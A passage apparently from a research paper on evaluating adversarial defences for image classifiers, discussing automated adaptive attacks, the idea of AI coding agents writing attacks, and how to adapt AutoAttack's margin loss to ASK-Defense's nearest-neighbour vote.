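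A standard suite makes results easier to compare and removes the temptation to tune an attack badly, but it cannot account for how a particular defence reaches its decisions. Tramèr and colleagues said that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues challenged this in 2021 with a program that assembles attacks from reusable parts and searches for the combination that works best on a given defence. They tested it on 24 defences and found it stronger than AutoAttack. People must still supply the parts, so the program could fail against a defence that takes a new kind of loss to break.

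AI coding agents could remove this restriction, because they can read a defence's source code, write a new loss and debug an attack that fails. Their successful attacks are easy to verify by checking that the image is within the budget and that the classifier mislabels it. An agent's failure to break a defence would be no stronger evidence of robustness than a human attacker's failure.

AutoAttack cannot run directly on the vote of ASK-Defense, because the vote has no logits to differentiate. Running it on the softmax output and passing the resulting images to the vote is a poor substitute, as the tests of the DkNN in *RAILS* showed. An evaluator could instead replace the logits with the logarithm of each class's total similarity, $\log S_c$. The margin loss would then compare the true class with its closest rival and would be positive only when the soft vote is wrong, which avoids the inconsistency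 in the ASK loss. The evaluator would have to update the references during the attack and check each image against the real vote, in which five neighbours count equally.
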